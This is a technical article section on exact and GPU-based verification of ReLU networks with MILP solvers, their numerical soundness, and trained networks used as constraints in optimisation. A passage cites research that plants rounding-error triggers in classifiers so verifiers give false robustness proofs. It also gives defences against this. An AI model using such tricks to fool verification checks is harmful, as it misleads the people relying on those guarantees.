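| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 2,278.6 | As one of several methods |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,813.6 | None described |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,725.5 | Only for linear programs |
| 7 | Bright | 2,048 | 1,000.5 | For some subproblems |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 665.3 | None |

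Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues conclude in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best tools propagate linear bounds on GPUs within branch and bound. Even Bright, which Elena Botoeva of the Venus team co-developed, now works this way and passes only some subproblems to a MILP solver.

A ready-made solver also saves programming work, but that advantage may be shrinking. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and it came within 3% of the winning score.

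The rankings are a limited test of MILP solving. A tool scores nothing on a benchmark it doesn't support, which penalises tools that handle only ReLU networks. The participants also propose many of the benchmarks and vote on which count. Time limits are mostly a few minutes or less, which leaves little time for slow methods to benefit from their tighter bounds.

### New bounds in every branch

When a MILP solver fixes one neuron's phase, the constants in the other neurons' big-M constraints may still be the ones computed before the search. Recomputing them can make a large difference. For example, a verifier might try to prove that the output of the small network from earlier never exceeds 2.5 by splitting only the range of x1.

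| Range of x1 | Range of both pre-activations | Bound with new triangles | Bound with the original triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −2 to 2 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 2.4 | 3 |

Two splits complete the proof if the verifier uses new triangles. If it keeps the original ones, the upper bound on the output stays at x1 + 2, so the part containing x1 = 1 always has a bound of 3, however many times the verifier splits x1.

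Bunel and colleagues found that this effect grows with depth. They also tested a version of their solver that, like Planet, splits on neurons and uses the same relaxation. This version clearly outperformed Planet because it rebuilt the relaxation in every branch.

Later GPU verifiers usually skipped this step to save time. For the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, whose updates take less computation. In Kaulen and colleagues' report, the team states that Clip-and-Verify can cut the total running time by more than half when verifying that a neural network keeps a controlled system stable.

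### Choosing where to split

A specialised verifier can use the network's layers to estimate the effect of each split before making it, whereas a general-purpose solver has no record that its binary variables belong to a network.

BaBSB computes quick bounds for both halves of every input's range and picks the most promising split. In the small network, halving the range of x1 gives bounds of 1.33 and 2.67, so one half needs no further splitting. Halving the range of x2 gives 2.67 for both halves. Compared with always splitting the widest range, BaBSB cut the number of branches on the aircraft networks about tenfold.

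For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* describes one family of rules that pass a vector of weights backwards through the network to estimate how strongly each neuron affects the output. If a neuron has no bias, its score is this estimate times the height of its triangle at s = 0. The score is zero if raising the neuron's output would lower the quantity the verifier is maximising, because the triangle's upper edge then doesn't loosen the bound. One backward pass scores every neuron, without solving any linear programs.

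### β-CROWN instead of a linear program

After each split, a MILP solver updates the linear program and solves it again, typically with the simplex algorithm. Simplex moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and each move depends on the previous one. A GPU is fast when it can perform many similar calculations at once, so simplex runs poorly on one.

CROWN needs only matrix multiplications, but it uses just part of the information in a split. If the split makes h1 inactive, CROWN can set h1 to 0. The split also implies x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which rules out half of the input square, but CROWN still maximises over the whole square. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) adds the missing condition through adjustable parameters called β.

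One claim to verify is that the small network's output is never less than x1. The first relaxation already proves this, but the arithmetic for one branch is short enough to serve as an example. If both neurons are inactive, the output is 0, so the quantity to bound (x1 minus the output) is x1. Its maximum over the square is 1, for instance at (1, 0), where both neurons are actually active.

In this branch, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0. An LP solver would add both as constraints and find a maximum of 0. β-CROWN moves them into the expression, with non-negative multipliers β1 and β2:

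x1 ≤ x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2).

This holds throughout the branch because neither expression in brackets is positive there. The right-hand side equals (1 − β1 − β2)·x1 + (β2 − β1)·x2, so its maximum over the square is

|1 − β1 − β2| + |β2 − β1|.

With both multipliers at 0, the bound is 1, as in CROWN. With both at 0.25 it is 0.5, and with both at 0.5 it is 0, matching the LP solver's answer. The verifier improves the multipliers by gradient descent and, like De Palma and colleagues' dual solvers, can stop at any time with a valid bound.

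In a deeper network, the condition applies to the pre-activation of a hidden neuron. β-CROWN adds the term when its backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer, then continues to the input. Each split therefore adds only one parameter per expression. Branches of the same network use the same sequence of matrix multiplications on different numbers, so a GPU can process many of them together. On MNIST networks, the experiments in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* used batches of 1,024 branches and 20 rounds of adjustment.

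Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN is up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. They also found that it generally gives better bounds than typical LP verifiers when it jointly optimises the bounds on hidden neurons, which those verifiers compute in advance and keep fixed.

### Many quick bounds or a few tight ones

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the smallest oval20 network, β-CROWN processed about 1,760 branches per second and Gurobi about 25. This speed more than made up for the additional branches β-CROWN needed.

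The slower method won in Bunel and colleagues' comparison, so speed alone doesn't determine which method is better. A looser bound is worth using if the verifier can process the additional branches in less time than the tighter bound would take. GPUs changed this trade-off by greatly reducing the time needed for each branch. Some verifiers vary their method with the problem. OVAL, which tied for third place in 2021, used β-CROWN for easier properties and De Palma and colleagues' Active Set solver for harder ones.

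Many competition problems need no branching. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by gradient descent, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN once each, and otherwise returns "unknown". It settled 46% of the problems in 2026 on a machine without a GPU. But about two thirds of its answers were counterexamples, which are little evidence of how good its bounds are. It proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN.

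### MILP inside other verifiers

Specialised verifiers still use MILP solvers where the problems are small enough. In 2021, α,β-CROWN used Gurobi to compute the tightest possible bounds for as many hidden neurons as time allowed. It used α-CROWN for the remaining neurons and then branched with β-CROWN. One of the benchmarks for which it needed Gurobi was the set of digit classifiers with 256 neurons per layer, where it proved 49 properties, ten more than any other tool. Bak and colleagues don't report a run without the MILPs, so it is uncertain how much the MILPs contributed to this result. The α,β-CROWN team found them helpful on some benchmarks even though the GPU machine had a weak CPU.

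Other tools used a MILP solver for only part of the work. ERAN, which tied with OVAL in 2021, encoded only some neurons with binary variables. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, gave the full MILP to some of its processors and ran its own search on the others. GCP-CROWN used a MILP solver only to generate cuts.

Specialised verifiers still leave some hard problems unsolved. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on 60,000 properties of six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, the verifier left 5% undecided overall and 14% for the worst network.

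### Binary variables for a few selected neurons

On networks trained without regard to verification, giving α,β-CROWN more time barely helps. For the digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, raising the time limit from 10 to 2,000 seconds increased the share of images proved robust from 33% to 40%. Each additional neuron that must be split can double the number of branches, but the number the verifier can process grows only in proportion to the time.

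*Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* proposes a verifier called Hybrid MILP for such cases. It first runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds. If the image is still undecided, it computes new neuron bounds layer by layer using partial MILPs, which keep only a few of the binary variables.

To choose those neurons, the verifier solves one linear program that maximises the pre-activation being bounded. It then looks at each unstable neuron in the layer before and compares its output in the LP solution with the real output, ReLU(s). The score is

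weight × (relaxed output − ReLU(s)).

A neuron with a negative weight scores zero because the linear program has already made the neuron's output as small as possible. For a neuron two layers back, the verifier replaces the relaxed output with the true one and estimates how the change would pass through the next layer.

The second layer added to the small network includes s3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5. If the LP solution is at the input (1, 1), the relaxed h1 is 2, which is also its real output, so its score is 0. The relaxed h2 is 1 instead of 0, so its score is 1. The paper proves that a neuron's score is never lower than the improvement from making that neuron exact on its own, so if the score is zero, a binary variable for that neuron alone would not help. However, a high score does not guarantee an improvement. Here, making h2 exact leaves the upper bound on s3 at 0.5, because the maximum moves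 to (1, −1), where h1 is too large.

In a test on one CIFAR-10 image, this rule needed four binary variables to match the accuracy that an older rule reached with 24. The older rule multiplied the absolute weight by the width of the neuron's interval. A third rule, based on backward influence like the rules used for branching, needed 22 variables to match the accuracy that the new rule reached with ten.

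For the classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, Hybrid MILP uses about 48 binary variables to bound each neuron in the second layer, about six for each neuron in the fifth, and about 14 for each output. Refined β-CROWN uses full MILPs to bound as many hidden neurons as it can before branching. The next table gives the percentage of 100 images that each method left undecided, with the average time per image in brackets.

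| Network | ReLUs | α,β-CROWN, 30 s limit | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 500 | 55% (19 s) | 50% (1,026 s) | 13% (92 s) | 13% (46 s) |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 1,600 | 55% (18 s) | 54% (1,083 s) | 16% (83 s) | 8% (78 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 51% (16 s) | 50% (1,002 s) | Too large | 10% (402 s) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 16,634 | 22% (9 s) | 20% (373 s) | Too large | 11% (417 s) |

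The full MILP encoding had left half of the images undecided on the first of these networks. The same solver is therefore much more useful for solving hundreds of small problems about hidden neurons than for solving the whole problem at once. Refined β-CROWN does equally well on this network, which suggests most of the gain comes from tighter bounds on hidden neurons. The selection rule matters more as networks grow and full MILPs become too slow.

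The comparison doesn't include GCP-CROWN, because the researchers had no access to CPLEX. Hybrid MILP also offers no advantage on easy problems. On a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN alone settled every image in about two seconds.

### Would a MILP solver on a GPU catch up?

Some general-purpose LP solvers now run on GPUs by replacing simplex with methods that mostly multiply matrices and vectors, as De Palma and colleagues' custom solvers did for neural networks in 2021. This could remove one disadvantage of MILP solving, particularly for large relaxations. GPU support alone would not give the solver a branching rule based on the network's layers or new neuron bounds after each split. Branch and bound also produces thousands of small, similar linear programs, so the solver would have to process them in batches to match β-CROWN.

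The competition hasn't tested general-purpose solvers running on GPUs. In Ladner and colleagues' report, the external LP and MILP solvers named in the tool descriptions are Gurobi, GLPK and HiGHS, and none of the descriptions mentions running a general-purpose solver on a GPU.

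## Can a MILP solver's verdict be trusted?

The big-M encoding is exact for a network that computes with real numbers. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Rounding can make the verdict wrong in two ways. It may cause an error in the solver, such as discarding a branch that contains a counterexample. Or the solver's verdict may be correct for the real-valued network but wrong for the deployed program, which rounds its own calculations. More accurate arithmetic in the solver removes the first kind of error, but it doesn't change what the deployed program does.

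### Solver tolerances

A solver that rounds its calculations can't enforce every constraint exactly. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi by default accepts constraint violations of up to 10^−6 and treats a variable as an integer if its value is within 10^−5 of a whole number.

A neuron with a negative pre-activation and an upper bound u of 1,000 should output 0, with z = 0. But the solver also accepts z = 0.00001 as 0, and the constraint y ≤ u·z then allows an output of 0.01. Gurobi's developers call this trickle flow, and Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes a setting that reduces it.

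The small network's true maximum is 2, which it reaches at several inputs, including (1, 1), where h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. The table gives the output that the solver could accept at (1, 1) if z2 = 0.00001 and the big-M constants of h2 are −M and M.

| M | Largest h2 accepted | Largest network output accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00002 | 2.00002 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 12 |

With M = 1,000, the solver could report a counterexample to the claim that the output never exceeds 2.005, even though the claim is true. Tight neuron bounds therefore make the answer more reliable and faster to compute.

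Large weights also amplify errors. A weight of 100 in the next layer turns an error of 0.01 into an error of 1. Gurobi recommends keeping all coefficients within six orders of magnitude, and treats any coefficient below 10^−13 as zero. Splitting a large coefficient into several small ones doesn't help. In one of Gurobi's examples, six equations that each multiply by 10 replace a single factor of 1,000,000, and a violation of 10^−6 in the first equation still grows to an error of 1 by the last. A deep network can amplify small violations in the same way, even if none of its weights is large.

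Stricter tolerances reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. If a property holds or fails by less than the tolerance, the solver's answer may depend on its settings. Gurobi also states that it can't provide a mathematical proof that a MILP solution is optimal.

Loosened constraints mainly produce false counterexamples. A false proof can arise if the solver rounds a dual bound to the wrong side of the threshold or marks a feasible branch as infeasible. A false counterexample can also lead to a false proof, because the solver may close a branch after accepting a solution there, even though the branch could still contain a real counterexample. If the solution turns out to be false, the verifier has to keep searching or return "unknown".

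### How often is a solver wrong?

In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) ran SCIP as a plain branch-and-bound solver and rechecked every decision to close a branch. They used 57 problems that are easy for floating-point solvers and 50 chosen for numerical difficulty.

| Problems | Runs without a wrong decision | Closed branches | Share closed wrongly |
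|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 of 57 | 20.0 million | 0.0002% |
| Numerically difficult | 25 of 50 | 8.4 million | 0.0054% |

Errors are rare, but a single error can make the solver's verdict wrong. On one of the difficult problems, SCIP wrongly closed one branch out of 7,414 and reported that the problem had no solution, although it has one. In verification, the same answer would count as a proof that no counterexample exists.

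Tightening SCIP's feasibility tolerance from 10^−6 to 10^−9 removed many but not all of the false solutions. It also enlarged the search trees, which gave the solver more chances to make errors. Both test sets date from 2011, before researchers encoded ReLU networks as MILPs, so the error rates for verification may differ.

### Verified images that the network misclassifies

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for false proofs from MIPVerify running with Gurobi. They used two robustly trained classifiers, limiting the change to each pixel to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched the permitted changes for an image that the network misclassified when run.

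They repeated the search with five methods of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The table gives the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a counterexample.

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
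| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

MIPVerify's proof was false in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. All five methods compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but when they give different results for an image, no single verdict can be right for all of them.

These images were deliberately borderline, so the experiment doesn't imply that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are false. A looser verifier is less prone to this problem because it fails to prove borderline cases. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. But this protection is accidental, and Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

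### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built small networks whose behaviour depends on a rounding error, and ran MIPVerify on them with Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. MIPVerify missed the counterexamples in every simple network they tried, with all three solvers.

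They then added a hidden trigger to the digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. MIPVerify reported an adversarial error of 4.38%, the same as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because a small change to any image could activate the trigger and alter the network's answer.

Zombori and colleagues also found that this attack can be countered by changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This did not affect the original classifier's accuracy or adversarial error. In the attacked network, it disables the trigger about half the time. In one case where the trigger still worked, MIPVerify now found counterexamples for 98.3% of the test images. A user can repeat the test with new random changes, or deploy the randomly changed network instead of the unchanged one. Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible, and this defence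 may not work against them.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not be enough either. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that computes with exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. It bounds how quickly the class scores can change as the input changes, rather than solving a MILP. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, the verifier gave false proofs for specially chosen images, but only at perturbation limits of about 2 × 10^−6 or less. A search found no false proofs for test images at the usual limits.

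Murray then altered the weights so that the networks behaved almost identically in real arithmetic but had far larger rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust, and at least 24 of those verdicts were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, at least 370, or 7.9%, were false.

An exact MILP solver would have the same weakness, since it also analyses the real-valued network. An attacker can design a network that misbehaves only in one deployment environment, with a particular numerical precision or order of operations. A verifier that makes no rounding errors can still miss this if it doesn't model that environment.

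### Rechecking counterexamples and adding margins

The simplest safeguard is to run the deployed program on every reported counterexample, which takes one pass through the network each time. This exposes false counterexamples, whether the solver or a difference between the MILP model and the program caused them, but proofs have no equally simple check.

A safety margin can make a robustness proof more reliable. The verifier might require the right class to win by at least 0.001, or prove robustness for changes of up to 0.1 but claim it only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that such margins guarantee nothing by themselves, because nobody knows how large the numerical errors are. An attacker who controls the weights can also make these errors larger.

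A margin becomes a guarantee if someone proves a limit on the rounding errors. Suppose the right class wins by at least 0.2 in real arithmetic, and rounding changes each score by at most 0.05 anywhere in the permitted region. The right class still wins by at least 0.1 in the deployed program. Murray's method computes such a limit in milliseconds per image and loses few proofs, except on CIFAR-10.

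A limit on rounding errors can also be too loose to be useful. ERAN's GPU version, which accounts for rounding throughout its bound calculations, lost most of its proofs on most of Murray's models at single precision.

### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can protect its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. Suppose the true upper bound on a pre-activation is 0.00000001, but ordinary rounding gives 0. The verifier would then treat the neuron as inactive and remove outputs that the real network can produce. Rounding up leaves the neuron unstable, which may add a binary variable but can't cause a false proof.

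The same principle makes dual bounds safe. Adding the two cuts h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, each with a multiplier of 1, proves that the small network's output never exceeds 2. If the solver returns 0.999999 for both multipliers, the terms no longer cancel exactly:

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.999998 + 0.000001·(h1 + h2).

Since each neuron outputs at most 2, the right-hand side is at most 2.000002. This bound is slightly looser but certainly valid, as long as the program rounds each step up.

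The correction needs finite bounds on the variables, which robustness problems always provide. Using only methods this fast, Hoen and Gleixner could confirm 94% of the closed branches on the easy problems and more than 99% on the difficult ones. For problems with unbounded variables, the shares fell to 65% and 95%.

### Exact solving and certificates

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, can solve MILPs without numerical tolerances. As Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, it stores the problem as exact fractions but uses safely rounded floating-point arithmetic for much of the search. It calls an exact LP solver when the bounds from this faster arithmetic fail, and at certain other points. It can store a network's floating-point weights exactly, because every finite floating-point number is a fraction.

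The table covers 350 runs on general benchmark problems that at least one version solved within two hours. The times are shifted geometric means.

| Version of SCIP | Runs solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 2,731 s |
| Floating-point, with only the features available in exact mode | 235 | 1,059 s |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 255 s |

Exact mode is almost 11 times as slow as the default. Much of the slowdown comes from missing features. For example, exact mode supports only one family of cuts. When both versions have the same features, exact mode is only 2.6 times as slow.

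These results don't show how quickly exact mode would verify neural networks. Jia and Rinard also point out that the verifier would have to calculate the neuron bounds exactly before it builds the MILP. If a bound is too tight, the MILP won't represent the network correctly, and even an exact solver's verdict about the network could be wrong.

Exact arithmetic doesn't rule out programming errors, so SCIP can also write a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can check. For the small network, a certificate could prove that the output never exceeds 2 in the branch where z1 = 0 as follows:

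1. The constraint h1 ≤ 2·z1 gives h1 ≤ 0.
2. Half of h2 ≤ 2·z2 plus half of h2 ≤ s2 + 2·(1 − z2) gives h2 ≤ s2/2 + 1.
3. Since s2 = x1 − x2 is at most 2, h2 is at most 2.
4. Adding the limits on h1 and h2 gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2.

The checker only has to multiply and add fractions. It then checks the other branches in the same way and confirms that the branches together cover every case. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking certificates takes no longer than solving the problem. One available checker has been formally verified. SCIP's certificates generally leave out presolve, the solver's simplifications before branching, so an error there could go unnoticed.

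*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes certificates for the verifier's other steps, including bound tightening and proofs that neurons are stable. The paper proves that the method is correct and works through small examples, but doesn't test it on trained networks. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the computation needed to check one step grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

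### Verifying the program that actually runs

A certificate for the real-valued network still doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. One solution is to deploy a quantised network, which uses integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided the numbers stay within range. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode these integer calculations exactly, so the MILP describes the program that runs. However, the user has to accept a quantised network, and the solver's tolerances still apply.

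Another approach is to verify the floating-point code directly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 problems. Without added models of mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers, but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. PeSCo declared ten false properties true, which is a more dangerous error.

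## How are trained networks used as constraints in other optimisation problems?

Engineers also use the encodings to optimise a process rather than to analyse the network. Part of the process may have no convenient formula, such as a chemical plant with a slow simulator or a factory known only through its records. They train a ReLU network, called a surrogate model, on simulations or records to imitate this part, then write the network as MILP constraints and add them to a larger problem. The larger problem has its own objective and limits, and often variables that never enter the network.

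### A factory with a learned cost

Suppose a factory can make between 0 and 10 tonnes a day and wants to make as much as possible on a budget of 14. A network with one hidden neuron has learned the daily cost from past records:

cost = 3·x − 2·h, with h = ReLU(x − 4).

The first four tonnes cost 3 each and every further tonne costs 1. The pre-activation lies between −4 and 6, so the complete program is:

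- maximise x, with 0 ≤ x ≤ 10
- h ≥ 0, h ≥ x − 4, h ≤ 6·z, h ≤ x − 4 + 4·(1 − z)
- 3·x − 2·h ≤ 14
- z is 0 or 1

The LP relaxation allows h to reach 0.6·x, which lowers the cost to 1.8·x and allows 7.78 tonnes. In the exact encoding, the factory can make at most 4 tonnes with z = 0. With z = 1 the cost is x + 8, so the factory can make 6 tonnes, which is the optimum.

If the learned cost were 3·x + 2·h, the program would need no binary variable, because a larger h would only use up budget. The same holds for whole networks that are input-convex, meaning their weights follow sign rules that make the output a convex function of the input. These networks suit only processes that are roughly convex.

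### What changes compared with verification?

A surrogate has to cover every setting the user might choose, not just a small box around one image, so few of its neurons are stable. Tsay trained ordinary networks to imitate three functions of two inputs and found almost every neuron unstable. With five hidden layers of 25 neurons, an average of at least 124.9 of the 125 were unstable. Gurobi minimised the output in about 2 to 4 seconds with two hidden layers and in 2 to 8 minutes with three. With five, it reached the 30-minute limit for all three functions.

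The solver also has to find the best input and prove that no other input is much better, so it can't stop once it has determined whether a difference is positive or negative.

Fischetti and Jo's 2018 paper includes an early problem of this kind. Besides searching for adversarial examples, they looked for the image that maximises a chosen neuron's output, which helps show what the neuron responds to. Any image is allowed, so the input region is as wide as possible.

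However, constraints elsewhere in the problem can help the solver by tightening the bounds on neurons. Grimstad and Andersson (2019) computed these bounds using limits on the network's output as well as its input. In the factory example, the first relaxation shows that no plan within the budget exceeds 7.78 tonnes. This lowers the upper bound on the pre-activation from 6 to 3.78, and a new relaxation with this bound allows only 6.90 tonnes. The next round gives 6.48, and later rounds approach 6. With a budget of 10 instead of 14, the third round limits x to 3.39, which proves the neuron inactive and removes its binary variable. These bounds don't hold for plans that exceed the budget, but the problem already excludes those plans. Grimstad and Andersson concluded that small ReLU networks are suitable surrogates.

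The user can usually choose the network. A surrogate only has to be accurate enough for the decision, so the user can make it smaller or sparser, or train it differently, if that makes the MILP easier to solve.

### Finding the worst power failure

A grid operator may want to know which few line failures would do the most damage. For any set of failed lines, the operator would adjust the generators to cut off as little demand as possible. Finding the worst set therefore means maximising this minimum cut in demand, and calculating the minimum involves the non-linear equations of alternating current.

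Cho, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neural Approximations for Bilevel Adversarial Problems in Power Grids*, replace the inner minimisation with a ReLU network. The network takes the status of every line and the demand across the grid as inputs, and predicts the minimum amount of demand cut off. They train it on inner problems they have already solved.

Maximising this prediction directly can select the wrong lines, especially for failures unlike those in the training data. Cho and colleagues therefore keep a relaxed form of the power-flow equations in the problem. The solver has to find an operating point for the damaged grid, and the demand cut off at that point is tied to the neural network's prediction. They also divide the grid into areas and remove most of the neural network's connections between areas, so the number of binary variables grows roughly in proportion to the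 size of the grid.

On standard test grids with 14 and 118 connection points, the method came within 5.8% of the conventional result on average and took less than a minute. Its gaps stayed below 20% on all test systems and were about half as large as those from maximising the network alone. The tests excluded failures that split the grid into separate parts.

### A proven optimum of an inaccurate model

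Suppose the factory's records contain no day above 5 tonnes, and that overtime pay raises the real cost of 6 tonnes to 17. The network extends its last straight piece and predicts 14. The solver proves that 6 tonnes is optimal for the model, but the plan is 3 over budget.

An optimiser is more likely to encounter such errors than random testing would suggest. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, point out that an optimiser searches for extreme points and so exploits small errors in a learned constraint. If the network underestimates the cost of some plans, the optimiser is likely to choose one of them. A low average error on test data is therefore weak evidence that the network is accurate for the chosen plan.

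The simplest remedy is to restrict the inputs to a box around the recorded inputs or to their convex hull. In the factory, this means x ≤ 5. The restriction also tightens the neuron bounds, but it excludes any better plans outside that region and does not correct the network's errors inside it.

Trust-region methods collect new data where the optimiser wants to go:

1. Optimise the surrogate within a limited region around the current plan.
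2. Run the real process or its simulator at the proposed plan.
3. Refine the surrogate with the result, and move or resize the region according to how well the prediction matched.
4. Repeat until the plan stops improving.

According to Ovalle and colleagues, these methods typically assume noise-free data, a differentiable model and the ability to query the true function. A factory with only historical records can't query the true function.

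The user can also train an ensemble of networks on random resamples of the existing data and require most of the networks, for example 90%, to predict that the plan meets the constraint. However, every network adds its own neurons and binary variables to the MILP, and the method does not guarantee that the plan will meet the constraint in the real process.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's errors on held-out data into a safety margin. Ovalle and colleagues use it as follows for a numerical prediction:

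1. Train the surrogate on part of the data.
2. Train a second model to predict the size of the surrogate's error at each input.
3. For every held-out example, divide the actual error by the predicted one.
4. For a 90% guarantee with 200 held-out examples, take the 181st smallest of these ratios, q.
5. Require the prediction to satisfy the constraint even after adding or subtracting q times the predicted error.

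If the predicted error in the factory is 0.5 everywhere and q is 2, the margin is 1. The learned cost must then be at most 13, so the factory makes 5 tonnes instead of 6. The MILP contains two models regardless of how many examples the user has.

Ovalle and colleagues tested their conformal method on a chemical reactor with five adjustable inputs and a minimum product flow. They solved 100 versions of the problem with different costs and checked each solution against the reactor's equations. The conformal method met the 90% target with all four types of surrogate they tried, while a single surrogate without a margin never did. Ensembles met it only when they were made of neural networks. The conformal method was about 100 times faster than those ensembles, but its objective values were about 7% worse.

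The guarantee depends on an assumption that is hard to check. Conformal prediction normally applies to new examples drawn from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but an optimiser picks its plan deliberately. Ovalle and colleagues assume that, among inputs with the same true feasibility, passing the tightened constraint doesn't change how often the error interval contains the true value. They found this approximately correct in their experiments and consider some assumption of this kind unavoidable. The assumption is least convincing where data are scarce. For example, if the factory's held-out records also stop at 5 tonnes, q contains no information about overtime.

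### Software for embedding networks

Several packages read a trained network and write its constraints automatically. They differ mainly in how much of the network they pass to the solver. A full-space formulation gives every neuron its own variables, like all the encodings in earlier sections. A reduced-space formulation substitutes each layer into the next and keeps only the inputs and outputs as variables. This makes the problem much smaller but leaves one long nested expression, so it mainly suits non-linear solvers and smooth activation functions. MathOptAI.jl, a Julia package, also offers a grey-box option, in which a non-linear solver uses only the network's values and derivatives. Such a solver can handle large networks but normally finds a local optimum, without proving that it is the global one.

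| Package | Builds models for | Ways to write a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi Machine Learning | Gurobi | Gurobi's built-in maximum constraint |
| OMLT | Pyomo, which connects to many solvers | Big-M, partition-based or complementarity constraints |
| PySCIPOpt-ML | SCIP | Big-M or SOS1 |
| MathOptAI.jl | JuMP, which connects to many solvers | Big-M, SOS1 or a quadratic constraint |

Turner and colleagues published SurrogateLIB, a library of test problems, together with PySCIPOpt-ML. Packages such as PySCIPOpt-ML leave the solving to other software, so their speed depends largely on the encoding and bounds they pass to it. Plate and colleagues measured the effect of the bounds in 2026, using OMLT and Gurobi on networks with five layers of 25 neurons. With the default bounds, Gurobi took 147 seconds on average. Computing tighter bounds with linear programs took about one second and cut the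 solve time to 49 seconds.

### Training for an easier MILP

Tsay adds terms to the training loss that penalise what makes the later MILP hard. The factory's neuron, with bounds −4 and 6, illustrates three of them:

- **Interval width.** The penalty is u − l, which is 10.
- **Distance to stability.** The penalty is the smaller of −l and u, which is 4. Training then pushes the nearer bound towards zero.
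- **Relaxation gap.** At a training point such as x = 4, the real network outputs a cost of 12. The relaxation allows h = 2.4 and a cost of 7.2, so the gap is 4.8.

Computing the relaxation gap requires solving a linear program at each training step, though one sampled point per step can be enough. The solver's dual values show how the LP optimum changes with the weights if the neuron bounds stay fixed. The width term roughly accounts for the weights' effect on those bounds, which is a reason to combine it with the relaxation gap.

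The table gives results for networks with five layers of 25 neurons that imitate the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local minima. Every term has a weight of 0.0001. The last two columns are ratios to ordinary training, averaged over three functions.

| Added term | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | Solve time | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | Over 1,800 s | 1 | 1 |
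| L1 regularisation | 123 | 89 | 1,304 s | 1.7 | 33 |
| Interval width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s | 2.5 | 0.78 |
| Distance to stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s | 3.0 | 0.80 |
| Relaxation gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s | 10.9 | 0.90 |
| Width and relaxation gap | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s | 10.3 | 0.89 |

The combined terms add about 1,000 seconds of training but save more than that in the first solve. L1 regularisation may be better than it looks here, because Tsay sums it over all weights instead of averaging, so the same setting has a stronger effect. All the terms reduce accuracy if they are set too high. At a setting of 0.01, the combined terms multiplied the test error by 43.

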